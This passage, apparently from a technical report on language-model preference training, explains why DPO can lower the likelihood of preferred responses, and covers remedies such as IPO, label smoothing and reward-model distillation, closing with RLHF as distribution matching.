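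*Unintentional Unalignment* extends the analysis to the vectors inside a language model. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector that represents the text so far by a vector that represents the token. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented one-dimensional example, the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 1, 1.5 and −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the negative direction, because 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. This lowers the score of "Never" most, lowers the score of "No" less, and raises the score of "Yes".

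### When the fall does harm

The same paper's experiments produced this outcome in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned three models of one to eight billion parameters on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one random prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The researchers call the first displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

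These runs rule out some earlier explanations, such as long responses or conflicts between training examples, because they used one prompt and one-token answers. Pal and colleagues, who had reported the fall earlier in 2024, attributed it to pairs with nearly identical wording. *Unintentional Unalignment* compared similarity of wording with a similarity score computed from the model's internal vectors. The researchers ranked the pairs in a dataset by each measure and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking. Similarity of wording barely predicted how the probability of the preferred responses changed. The more similar the internal vectors were, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the least similar groups they gained probability.

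One experiment used DPO for safety training. For each unsafe prompt, a model wrote two answers, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Most labels in that version were random, but the loss treated each as a certain preference.

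Restricting training to the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate instead. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem. DPO therefore causes this failure only with some training data. *Unintentional Unalignment* notes that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in that setting.

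Later experiments also examined the length of training. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With an alternative loss that keeps the model closer to the reference model as a response's probability falls, the rate stayed at about 51% throughout, so the summaries didn't get worse but hardly improved on the original model's. These results show only a correlation between falling probabilities and worse summaries, since repeated passes can cause other kinds of overfitting.

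Pipano and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the network. The DPO loss follows both from the RLHF objective and from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The second objective doesn't penalize moving probability to other responses. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, every response in the dataset ends with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

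The preferred response's likelihood can fall during training and still end above its starting point. *ACPO* (2026) describes a vision-language model in which the preferred responses' implicit reward rose, then declined to about +2, so they were still more likely than under the reference model. The rejected responses' reward fell to −25. The gap of 27 implies a chance of about two in a trillion that an annotator would choose the rejected response, whereas the annotators in the studies by Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs.

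Researchers are still investigating the cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the fall to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and finds that the fall is concentrated on outlier tokens. If a few unusual tokens account for most of the lost log-probability, the whole response can become far less likely while the model's typical output changes little. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls the fall a critical issue and treats similar pairs as too noisy for a DPO-style loss to fit directly.

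### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues address the infinite gap by changing the objective. They define a family called ΨPO, in which the policy maximises

E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that supplied the training responses, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. (The original uses τ where this report uses β.) If Ψ is the log-odds, log[q/(1 − q)], and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

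Log-odds put great weight on near-certainty. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. At a probability of 1 the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any KL penalty. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which can't exceed 1. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against μ, which we can write as v(y), and the usual formula gives the optimum

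π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(v(y)/β).

The log-ratio gap between two responses should therefore be m = [v(y) − v(y′)]/β. Nobody observes v directly, but a label gives a noisy indication of it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when both responses are independent draws from μ, one can regress m on I/β, where I is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each record enters twice, once in each order. In the order (y_w, y_l) the target is 1/β, and in the reverse order the gap is −m and the target is zero. The average of the two squared errors is

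½[(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for a pair is (m − 1/(2β))². It is lowest when the gap m is 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. With two equally likely responses and an annotator who always prefers the first, IPO gives the first a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1 and 0.62 at β = 1, while DPO gives it a probability of 1 at any β.

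The drawback is that IPO does not maximize the likelihood of the labels, so m no longer estimates the log-odds of a choice. If 75% of many annotators prefer one response, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is 0.25/β under IPO and 1.1/β under DPO. If 95% prefer it, the gaps are 0.45/β and 2.9/β. When annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and labels are plentiful, DPO recovers the reward differences, while IPO recovers differences in win rate, which depend on the other responses in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's solution in terms of the preferences, the reference model and the sampling distribution.

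A fixed target for every pair can also make redundant evidence harmful. Suppose that B beats A and C beats B, and that the reference model gives all three responses the same probability. IPO at β = 0.1 then places C 10 above A in log-probability. If an annotator confirms that C beats A, the new pair has a target of 5, and the fitted distance shrinks to 6.7. Fisch and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks in this way for chains of any length.

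A finite gap also does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes likely. IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference model's log-ratio, so a model that fits the objective perfectly can still favor the rejected response if the reference model strongly favored it, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio within a pair but not how far either probability moves from the reference model. Both probabilities can still fall together, and in the single-token experiments of *Unintentional Unalignment* the preferred answer lost probability under IPO too.

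### Other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as standard practice. But training stops at the same time for every pair. Fisch and colleagues expect preferred responses to collapse first in pairs whose two responses are similar, so a developer who stops early enough to prevent this will underfit pairs whose responses differ more.

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing rate ε, the loss for a pair is

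−(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm),

which is lowest at βm = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 0.1 this is 2.2, so at β = 0.1 the gap stops at 22 and the modelled probability of the label stops at 0.9. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers doesn't have this effect, because for a single label the likelihood still rises with the gap all the way to infinity. Smoothing gives every pair the same target, whether the choice was obvious or a toss-up, while a reward model can supply a different soft label for each pair.

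A third option adds a supervised loss, −λ log π_θ(y_w | x), which grows as the preferred response becomes less likely. In the earlier example, the move from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers the DPO loss by 0.20 but raises this term by 2.3λ, so it increases the total loss once λ exceeds about 0.09. The rejected response's probability can still go to zero, and the gap remains unbounded.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the extra term. Its method seeks the best policy against an adversary that chooses the reward function to make the policy's advantage over a baseline policy small, but is penalized for fitting the labels badly. This discourages the policy from favouring responses whose estimated reward is high only because the data barely constrain it. In the practical version of the objective, the supervised loss provides this protection.

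Results with the supervised loss are mixed. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, but filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes a different way of handling difficult pairs. With LLaMA-3-8B, this method did better than both DPO plus a supervised loss and Pal and colleagues' modified DPO loss, although papers often report such results for the methods they propose.

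Finally, a developer can add an explicit KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues use the forward KL, from the reference model to the policy, which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model can produce. When the training responses are samples from the reference model, one can approximate the penalty by −λ[log π_θ(y_w) + log π_θ(y_l)], which resists a fall in the probability of either response. If the probability of the preferred response is held fixed, the effects of the preference loss and the penalty on the rejected response balance at βm = log(β/λ − 1). With λ at a tenth of β, this is 2.2, the same as for 10% label smoothing. *Beyond RLHF* adds the reverse KL to preference MLE, which does little to stop the probability of a rejected response from falling towards zero, because a response that the policy almost never produces adds almost nothing to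 the penalty.

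## Training the policy to copy a reward model's preferences

In reward-model distillation, a reward model serves as the policy's teacher. The policy learns to reproduce the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair, so every pair has its own finite target. Training can use a fixed dataset, as in DPO, and needs no reinforcement learning.

### The procedure

The developer first fits a reward model to the preference pairs with the usual logistic loss. This step can take little compute, because training a shallow network on top of a frozen language model is usually enough, according to *Beyond RLHF*. The developer then uses the reward model to score both responses in every pair once, and stores the scores. Fisch and colleagues point out that this scoring can run entirely in parallel and is much faster than generating text. Finally, the developer trains the policy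 on the stored scores. The reward model isn't used during this training, so it can be much larger than the policy.

Let Δ be the reward model's gap, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and let m again be the log-ratio gap, log[π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − log[π_θ(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)]. The policy's implicit reward gap is βm, and training tries to make βm equal to Δ. If the reward model scores the first response 1.1 higher, the soft label is σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, and at β = 0.1 the policy should stop at m = 11. The table shows how strongly gradient descent pushes m at different points, with negative numbers for a push back towards zero:

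| Gap m | Hard label (DPO) | Soft label of 0.75 | Squared loss with Δ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −0.013 | −0.18 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −0.024 | −0.78 |

Both forms of distillation stop at 11 and pull the policy back if it overshoots, while the hard label never stops pushing.

A finite target can still be bad if the reward model has overfitted. If the reward model gives the pair a gap of 10, for instance, the soft label is 0.99995 and the policy's target is m = 100. The developer therefore still has to regularise the reward model, for example by stopping its training early.

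### Three losses

Three published methods follow this procedure with different losses. Fisch and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two reward gaps. REBEL, an algorithm by Gao and colleagues (2024), uses essentially the same loss but applies it online, to responses sampled during training. *Beyond RLHF* compares preference probabilities instead of rewards, in a loss it calls preference distillation. Here p̂ = σ(Δ) is the reward model's soft label, and ℓ = log π_θ(y₁) − log π_θ(y₂) is the gap between the policy's own log-probabilities:

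| Method | Loss for one pair | Policy with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | (Δ − βm)² | proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) |
| REBEL | (m − ηΔ)² | proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr) |
| Preference distillation | −p̂ log σ(γℓ) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−γℓ) | proportional to exp(r/γ) |

With η = 1/β, the first two losses differ only by a factor of β². The third is the cross-entropy between the reward model's choice probabilities and the policy's, and it is lowest when γℓ = Δ. Its optimum differs from theirs because, like preference MLE, it leaves the reference model out of the comparison. In practice, *Beyond RLHF* adds a separate KL penalty. For the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and rewards of 0, 1.1 and 2.2, reward distillation at β = 1 ends at the RLHF policy, (0.16, 0.28, 0.56). Preference distillation at γ = 1 without the penalty ends at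 (0.08, 0.23, 0.69). Replacing γℓ with βm in the cross-entropy gives all three losses the same optimum.

*Beyond RLHF* derives its loss by treating the reward model as a simulated annotator. One could sample labels from this annotator and train on them by preference MLE, but the sampling would add noise. Averaging the loss over the labels it might produce removes the noise and gives the cross-entropy with p̂ as a soft label. *Beyond RLHF* objects that the statistics of preferences give no reason to choose the squared loss over an absolute one, for example. When the policy can match every gap exactly, this objection makes no practical difference, because any loss minimized only by a perfect match leads to the same policy.

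The choice between the squared loss and the cross-entropy matters when the policy cannot match the reward model exactly. Suppose a policy must use one implicit reward gap for two equally common pairs, and the reward model's gaps for them are 0 and 5. The squared loss is minimized at the average gap, 2.5. The cross-entropy is minimized at the average preference probability, (0.5 + 0.993)/2 ≈ 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. Near a perfect match, the cross-entropy multiplies each squared error in the gap by p̂(1 − p̂)/2, so a small error on the pair with a gap of 5 counts about 1/38 as much as the same error on the pair with a gap of 0.

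A reward model's largest gaps are often its least reliable, because labels provide little evidence for telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 (preference probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998). The cross-entropy is largely insensitive to errors in these gaps. But the RLHF policy depends on them. At β = 0.1, changing a gap by one point changes the two responses' relative probability by a factor of about 22,000. If the developer trusts the reward model's largest gaps, the squared loss preserves more of what the model learned.

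The source of the responses also affects the compromise. An offline method fits the gaps between responses in the dataset, while an online method such as REBEL fits the gaps between responses that the policy currently writes. If each online round uses the latest policy as its reference, the effects accumulate. Ten exact fits with η = 1 multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(10r), the same as a single fit at β = 0.1. A constraint must then stop the policy from drifting further each round. *Beyond RLHF* used the same KL penalty for REBEL as for RLHF in its summarisation tests.

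### Equivalence with RLHF

Fisch and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that any policy minimising the squared reward-distillation loss, out of all possible policies, also maximises the RLHF objective for the same reward and β. The theorem assumes that every reward is finite, that the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability, and that every prompt and every pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

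The proof has two steps. First, the RLHF policy satisfies βm = Δ for every pair, so its loss is zero. Second, any policy with zero loss has the same log-probability gaps between responses as the RLHF policy. Since probabilities sum to one, the two policies are identical.

The theorem doesn't assume that the reward follows the Bradley-Terry model. The teacher could be a classifier, a model trained with a ranking loss or a hand-written rule. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the special case in which the teacher gives every recorded winner a reward of 1 and loser a reward of 0 (up to a rescaling of β). However, if the rewards don't come from a choice model, their scale is arbitrary. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

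The condition on the data is much harder to meet. It is stronger than the proof needs, since zero loss fixes the whole policy if chains of pairs connect all the responses to a prompt. But no dataset of real text meets even this weaker condition, and many have just one pair per prompt. For such a prompt, the loss fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose that both responses start at 0.10, with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.1, so that the first should become three times as likely as the second. The loss is zero if the policy gives them 0.15 and 0.05, but also if it gives them 0.003 and 0.001. Distillation stops the ratio from growing without limit, but it doesn't stop both probabilities from falling together.

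More pairs would help, and a distillation loss can use pairs that no annotator has seen. If a developer samples 10 responses to a prompt and scores each one, those 10 scores give 45 pairs and fix the relative probabilities of all 10 responses. Fisch and colleagues stress that the supply of unlabelled pairs is potentially unlimited. In their summarisation experiments, though, they trained the policy on the same pairs as the reward model, so those results don't show how much extra pairs help.

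### What the reward model adds

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) raise the same objection as Swamy and colleagues. The objection is that passing the labels through a reward model should not help, because by the data processing inequality it adds no information.

But the objection only concerns the best possible use of the labels. A policy trained directly on hard labels may use them badly, and a reward model can turn them into a form that is easier to learn from. Suppose that 20 similar pairs have one label each, and that in 15 of them the annotator preferred the answer with a worked example. A reward model that picks up this pattern gives all 20 pairs a soft label near 0.75, whereas the hard labels treat the worked example as certainly better in 15 pairs and certainly worse in the other five. If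 the policy generalised across the pairs exactly as the reward model does, it would also reach about 0.75, so the advantage depends on the two networks learning differently from the same data.

Zhang and colleagues compared how well a reward model and a DPO policy predict preferences. They first trained a large reward model on human judgements of chatbot dialogues and treated its scores as the truth, both to relabel the data and to grade the results. They then trained a smaller reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint, with the same labels and optimisation settings. On held-out pairs, the smaller reward model's predictions were closer to the large model's preference probabilities than those implied by the DPO policy. The smaller reward model was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses to a prompt.

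In a second test, Zhang and colleagues chose the winner of each training pair at random, so there was no real preference to learn. Over three passes through the data, the DPO policy's training loss fell almost to zero, while its loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. The reward model's loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from random guessing. They conclude that the policy belongs to a richer class of models. They note that in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million parameters, while the layer that produces a reward has about 2,000.

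The parameter count is weak evidence, because training also adjusted the rest of the network, which was the same size in both cases. Large networks with a single output can often memorise random labels if trained for long enough. A safer reading is that, under these settings, the policy memorised individual labels much faster than the reward model did. This difference in speed would be enough to make the reward model's soft labels useful.

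Soft labels also make the training loss less noisy. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer one response and that the policy already predicts this correctly. A single hard label gives a loss of 0.29 or 1.39, depending on which annotator supplied it. A soft label of 0.75 always gives 0.56, which is the average hard-label loss across annotators. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss computed from the true preference probabilities never varies more between samples than the loss computed from hard labels. A developer only has the reward model's estimates of those probabilities, so the benefit depends on how accurate the estimates are.

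Some teachers bring in new information. A reward model built on a larger language model carries over what that model learned from its own training text, and an existing reward model may have been trained on preference labels that the policy's dataset lacks. Experiments with such teachers can't show whether distillation itself helps. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is more informative, because the teacher and the student had the same size, starting point and labels.

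### Combining hard and soft labels

Zhang and colleagues call their method DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization). Its loss is a weighted average of two terms, with weight α on the DPO loss and 1 − α on the cross-entropy with the reward model's soft label. The policy's side of the comparison is σ(βm) in both terms, so the reference model stays in. The average is equivalent to a single soft label for the recorded winner,

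α + (1 − α) p̂,

where p̂ is the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better. At α = 1 this is DPO, and at α = 0 it is pure distillation.

When α = 0.5 and the reward model gives a response a 75% chance of winning, that response's target is 0.875 if the annotator chose it, and at β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap stops at about 19. If the annotator chose the other response, the target for that choice is 0.625, and the gap stops at about 5 in its favour. When α is at least 0.5, the reward model can weaken a label but cannot reverse it. With a smaller α, it can reverse a label if it gives the annotator's choice a low enough probability.

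The table compares DP3O with other methods in the controlled setting, using policies with 2.8 billion parameters. The win rate is the average of two rates, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the data. The middle columns show what happened when the researchers flipped 30% or 45% of the labels at random:

| Method | Win rate (%) | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
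|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 | 0.92 |
| DPO with 30% label smoothing | 54.67 | 42.29 | 37.53 | 0.91 |
| Reward distillation | 64.59 | 55.26 | 37.83 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 | 2.67 |

Label smoothing gave every pair the same finite target but did worse than DPO with the original labels, even though the 30% smoothing rate roughly matched how often those labels favored the worse response. All the runs made a single pass through the data, so they probably ended long before an infinite target could do much harm. The gain from DP3O therefore seems to come from giving each pair a different target.

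DP3O also did better than reward distillation, but the difference may not come from its cross-entropy loss. DP3O can also mix in the hard labels, and the researchers used the same β and learning rate for every method instead of tuning each one. In a second comparison, from *Beyond RLHF*, preference distillation beat REBEL by one to three percentage points on summaries. Both results come from papers that propose the cross-entropy version.

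Iterative DPO is an online method. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote eight responses to every prompt in a new batch, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, with 42% less training time. On the unflipped labels, DP3O scored nearly five points lower, so new responses seem to provide a benefit that soft labels alone do not. When they used soft labels in the iterative procedure too, its win rate rose to 74.25%. When they replaced the separate reward model with the policy's own implicit reward, the win rate fell to 66.76%.

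The gains were smaller on larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. After correction for length, Mistral won 17.6% of comparisons when trained with DP3O, 16.6% with plain reward distillation and 15.1% with DPO. Llama won 19.3% with DP3O, but plain reward distillation (17.3%) did worse than DPO (18.2%). Without the length correction, DPO was slightly ahead of DP3O on Llama, at 15.5% against 15.3%.

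*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an earlier method that also learns from both labels and rewards, called DRDO (direct reward distillation and policy-optimization). The researchers first train a reward model, the oracle, with an added loss for generating text. This keeps its internal representations useful for language, which they expect to help it score unfamiliar responses. They then train the student on two loss terms, without a reference model. One term is a regression that matches the oracle's reward differences, and the other learns from the binary labels, giving more weight to pairs that are hard for the student.

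Nath and colleagues focus mainly on pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split. A hard label treats such a pair as a clear win for one response, and they argue that DPO handles these pairs poorly. In their experiments on UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries, DRDO achieved higher expected rewards than both DPO and the ensemble version of reward distillation, and on average it was more robust to noisy labels.

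One of their arguments against reward distillation appears to be mistaken. In Lemma 2, they claim that on evenly split pairs, reward distillation drives the ratio between the two responses' probabilities to infinity, as DPO can. Under their assumptions, rewards are finite and an even split means equal rewards, so the squared loss is lowest at m = 0, where neither response has become more likely relative to the other. This agrees with Fisch and colleagues' Proposition 6, which puts the optimum at a finite gap of Δ/β for any finite rewards.

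### When the reward model is wrong

A policy trained by distillation copies the reward model's mistakes. If the true preference for a response is 75% and the reward model estimates 60%, pure distillation at β = 0.1 stops at a log-ratio gap of about 4 instead of 11, no matter how many pairs the developer adds. Hard labels are individually noisy but correct on average. In Zhang and colleagues' bound on the policy's error, lowering α reduces this noise but adds a term proportional to 1 − α times the reward model's average error. They conclude that whether distillation helps depends on the problem.

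In the experiment with flipped labels, the reward model became a worse teacher. With 45% of the labels flipped, a true preference of 75% appears in the data as 52.5%, so the reward model had little to learn from. DP3O's lead over DPO shrank to about two points. Iterative DPO collapsed, with a win rate of 19% after the first round and 11% after the third, because it treated the reward model's predictions as certain and trained on them repeatedly. A soft label near 0.5 does much less damage because training on it barely changes the policy.

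Zhang and colleagues also tried teachers of a different kind from the source of the labels. A language model acting as a judge supplied the true preferences, and they trained the policies by pure distillation. An ordinary reward model agreed with the judge on 82.4% of pairs, and the policy trained on its soft labels beat the starting model 77.1% of the time. A small language model prompted to say which response was better agreed with the judge on only 52.2% of pairs, barely above chance, but the policy trained on its labels still won 70.4% of the time. The more accurate teacher produced the better policy, but a 30-point difference in accuracy led to only a seven-point difference in win rate, so the win rate must partly reflect something other than the quality of the teacher.

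#### Pessimism over several reward models

Fisch and colleagues respond to an unreliable teacher by using several. They assume that the developer has a family of plausible reward models and look for the policy that does best under whichever member is least favourable to it:

max over π of min over i of { E_π[rᵢ] − E_{π_ref}[rᵢ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The first two terms give the policy's improvement over the reference model, as measured by reward model i. Reward models have arbitrary zero points, so if we didn't subtract the reference model's reward, the reward model with the lowest scores would always count as the worst case.

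Suppose three responses A, B and C are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, and another scores them 0, 1 and −1. Both score B above A, but the first scores C highest and the second scores it lowest. The pessimistic policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.18, 0.49 and 0.33. It moves probability from A to B and leaves C at one-third, because changing C's probability in either direction would be worse under one of the two reward models.

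A family of reward models that is too small may not contain a good approximation to the true reward, but if the family is too large, every change to the policy will lower the reward under some member, and the policy will stay at the reference model.

To avoid reinforcement learning, Fisch and colleagues convert the problem into another distillation loss. Their Theorem 2 states that the pessimistic policy is whichever of the family's RLHF policies is closest to the reference model in forward KL. The proof exchanges the order of the maximum and the minimum, which requires the family to include all weighted averages of its members, so the theorem can fail for a short list of reward models. In the example, applying it would give the RLHF policy for the second reward model, (0.24, 0.67, 0.09), which scores below the reference model under the first. The true pessimistic policy is the RLHF policy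 for an average of the two reward models, with a reward of about 0.62 for C.

The practical loss has two parts:

min over i of (squared distillation loss for rᵢ) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

The policy only has to match one member of the family, and the forward KL penalty favours one that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Fisch and colleagues take the minimum separately for each small batch of training examples, so the policy can match different reward models on different examples. The penalty has a similar effect with a single reward model. The policy can match any set of rewards close enough to the teacher's, and the penalty selects the set that keeps the policy nearest to the reference model. Fisch and colleagues also found that the penalty slowed the fall in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

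#### Experiments with biased labels

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on data in which length was a misleading clue. They trained an oracle reward model on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The longer summary then won 61% of the time when the two differed in length by at least 10%. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, and scored the trained policies with the oracle. A set with a low percentage trains the policy to favour short summaries, which the oracle does not generally score higher.

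One experiment compared DPO and IPO with three forms of reward distillation: from a single reward model, from a single reward model with the KL penalty, and from an ensemble of five reward models. Each member of the ensemble trained on a subset with a different length bias, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less in the training set, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble was generally the best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the KL penalty but no reward model did no better than distillation, which suggests that the gains came from copying rewards and not just from staying near the reference model.

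The researchers also recorded which member of the ensemble the policy matched most closely on each example. When its training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. This may explain how the ensemble corrected the bias. But the researchers built the ensemble knowing that length was the misleading clue, and developers often do not know what is wrong with their data. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain.

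Without an artificial bias, the methods performed almost equally well. On a dataset of helpful dialogues, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, distillation from one reward model in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model won 48.2% and lost the same share. These 2024 results support distillation mainly as protection against unrepresentative labels. In 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found a somewhat larger benefit on clean data, though mostly for their own version of distillation.

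### Other methods called distillation

Researchers also use "distillation" for methods with other teachers. To train Zephyr, a chat model released in 2023, Hugging Face had a stronger model, GPT-4, rate responses written by a range of models. The developers turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained Zephyr on them with ordinary DPO. They called this distilled DPO, but it is a different method from the "distilled DPO" of Fisch and colleagues. Zephyr's teacher is GPT-4 as an annotator, and the student receives only hard labels. The problem of the infinite gap therefore remains, but the information objection doesn't apply, because GPT-4's judgements are new data.

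Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy, by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This improves the output but takes about n times as much compute per answer. Best-of-n distillation (BOND) trains the policy so that a single sample is distributed like the best of n. The teacher is the combination of a language model and a reward model. With n = 4, the selected response is in the top quarter of the model's output, ranked by reward, 68% of the time, since 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reward distillation trains the policy to match the differences between them.

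On-policy distillation does not need preferences. The student writes a response, and a teacher, usually a larger language model, computes probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, training lowers the student's probability for that specific token, whereas a reward model typically gives one score for the whole response. Like REBEL, the method trains on the student's own text, and like Hinton and colleagues' original procedure, it copies a full set of probabilities. It requires access to the teacher's token probabilities and, in its simplest form, a shared vocabulary.

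## Reinforcement learning as fitting a target distribution

The second stage of RLHF has the same structure as on-policy distillation. The policy generates the responses, and the teacher is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by its exponentiated reward. This teacher is a well-defined distribution, although its normalising constant is intractable. Maximum likelihood also fits a policy to a target distribution, which may or may not be the same as this one.

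### A reverse KL to the reweighted reference model

With π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z as the optimal policy, the derivation of DPO rewrote the RLHF objective as a constant minus a multiple of the reverse KL from the policy to π*:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

DPO uses only the policy for which the last term is zero. But the identity holds for every policy, so even if a network cannot represent π*, maximising the RLHF objective selects the representable policy with the smallest reverse KL to π*. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues prove both results in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022).

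The earlier example had reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, rewards of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, and β = 1. Three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference model | RLHF objective | KL to π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Always response C | 2.20 | 1.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| π* | 1.54 | 0.38 | 1.16 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to log Z, or 1.16, apart from rounding. A policy that always writes C earns the most reward but has a lower objective than the untrained reference model, because it is further from π*.

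Without the KL term, the optimal policy would always write C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They point out that it would occur even with a perfect reward function and unlimited exploration, because any probability on a response other than the best lowers the expected reward. On this view, the KL term helps define what the policy should become, as well as protecting against a faulty reward model.

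### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. The prior is the reference model, which gives each response's probability before the reward is taken into account. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and normalises the result to give π*.

To turn the evidence into a probability, they assume that rewards are never positive, so exp r(y) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that a response is acceptable. For instance, if r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, π* at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

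Subtracting 2.20 from every reward in the example meets this condition without changing π*. The acceptance probabilities become 1/9 for A, 1/3 for B and 1 for C. Of 1,000 responses from the reference model, about 500 are A, 300 are B and 200 are C. Accepting them at these rates keeps about 56, 100 and 200, which are 16%, 28% and 56% of the total, as in π*. 1/β sets how many times the evidence counts, so at β = 0.5 each response has to pass the same test twice. That leaves about 6, 33 and 200, and C makes up 84% of the total.

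Discarding responses in this way produces samples from π* without any training, but it is slow when acceptable responses are rare. Training a policy is the alternative, and the RLHF objective follows from a standard inequality:

log Σ π_ref(y) exp r(y) ≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

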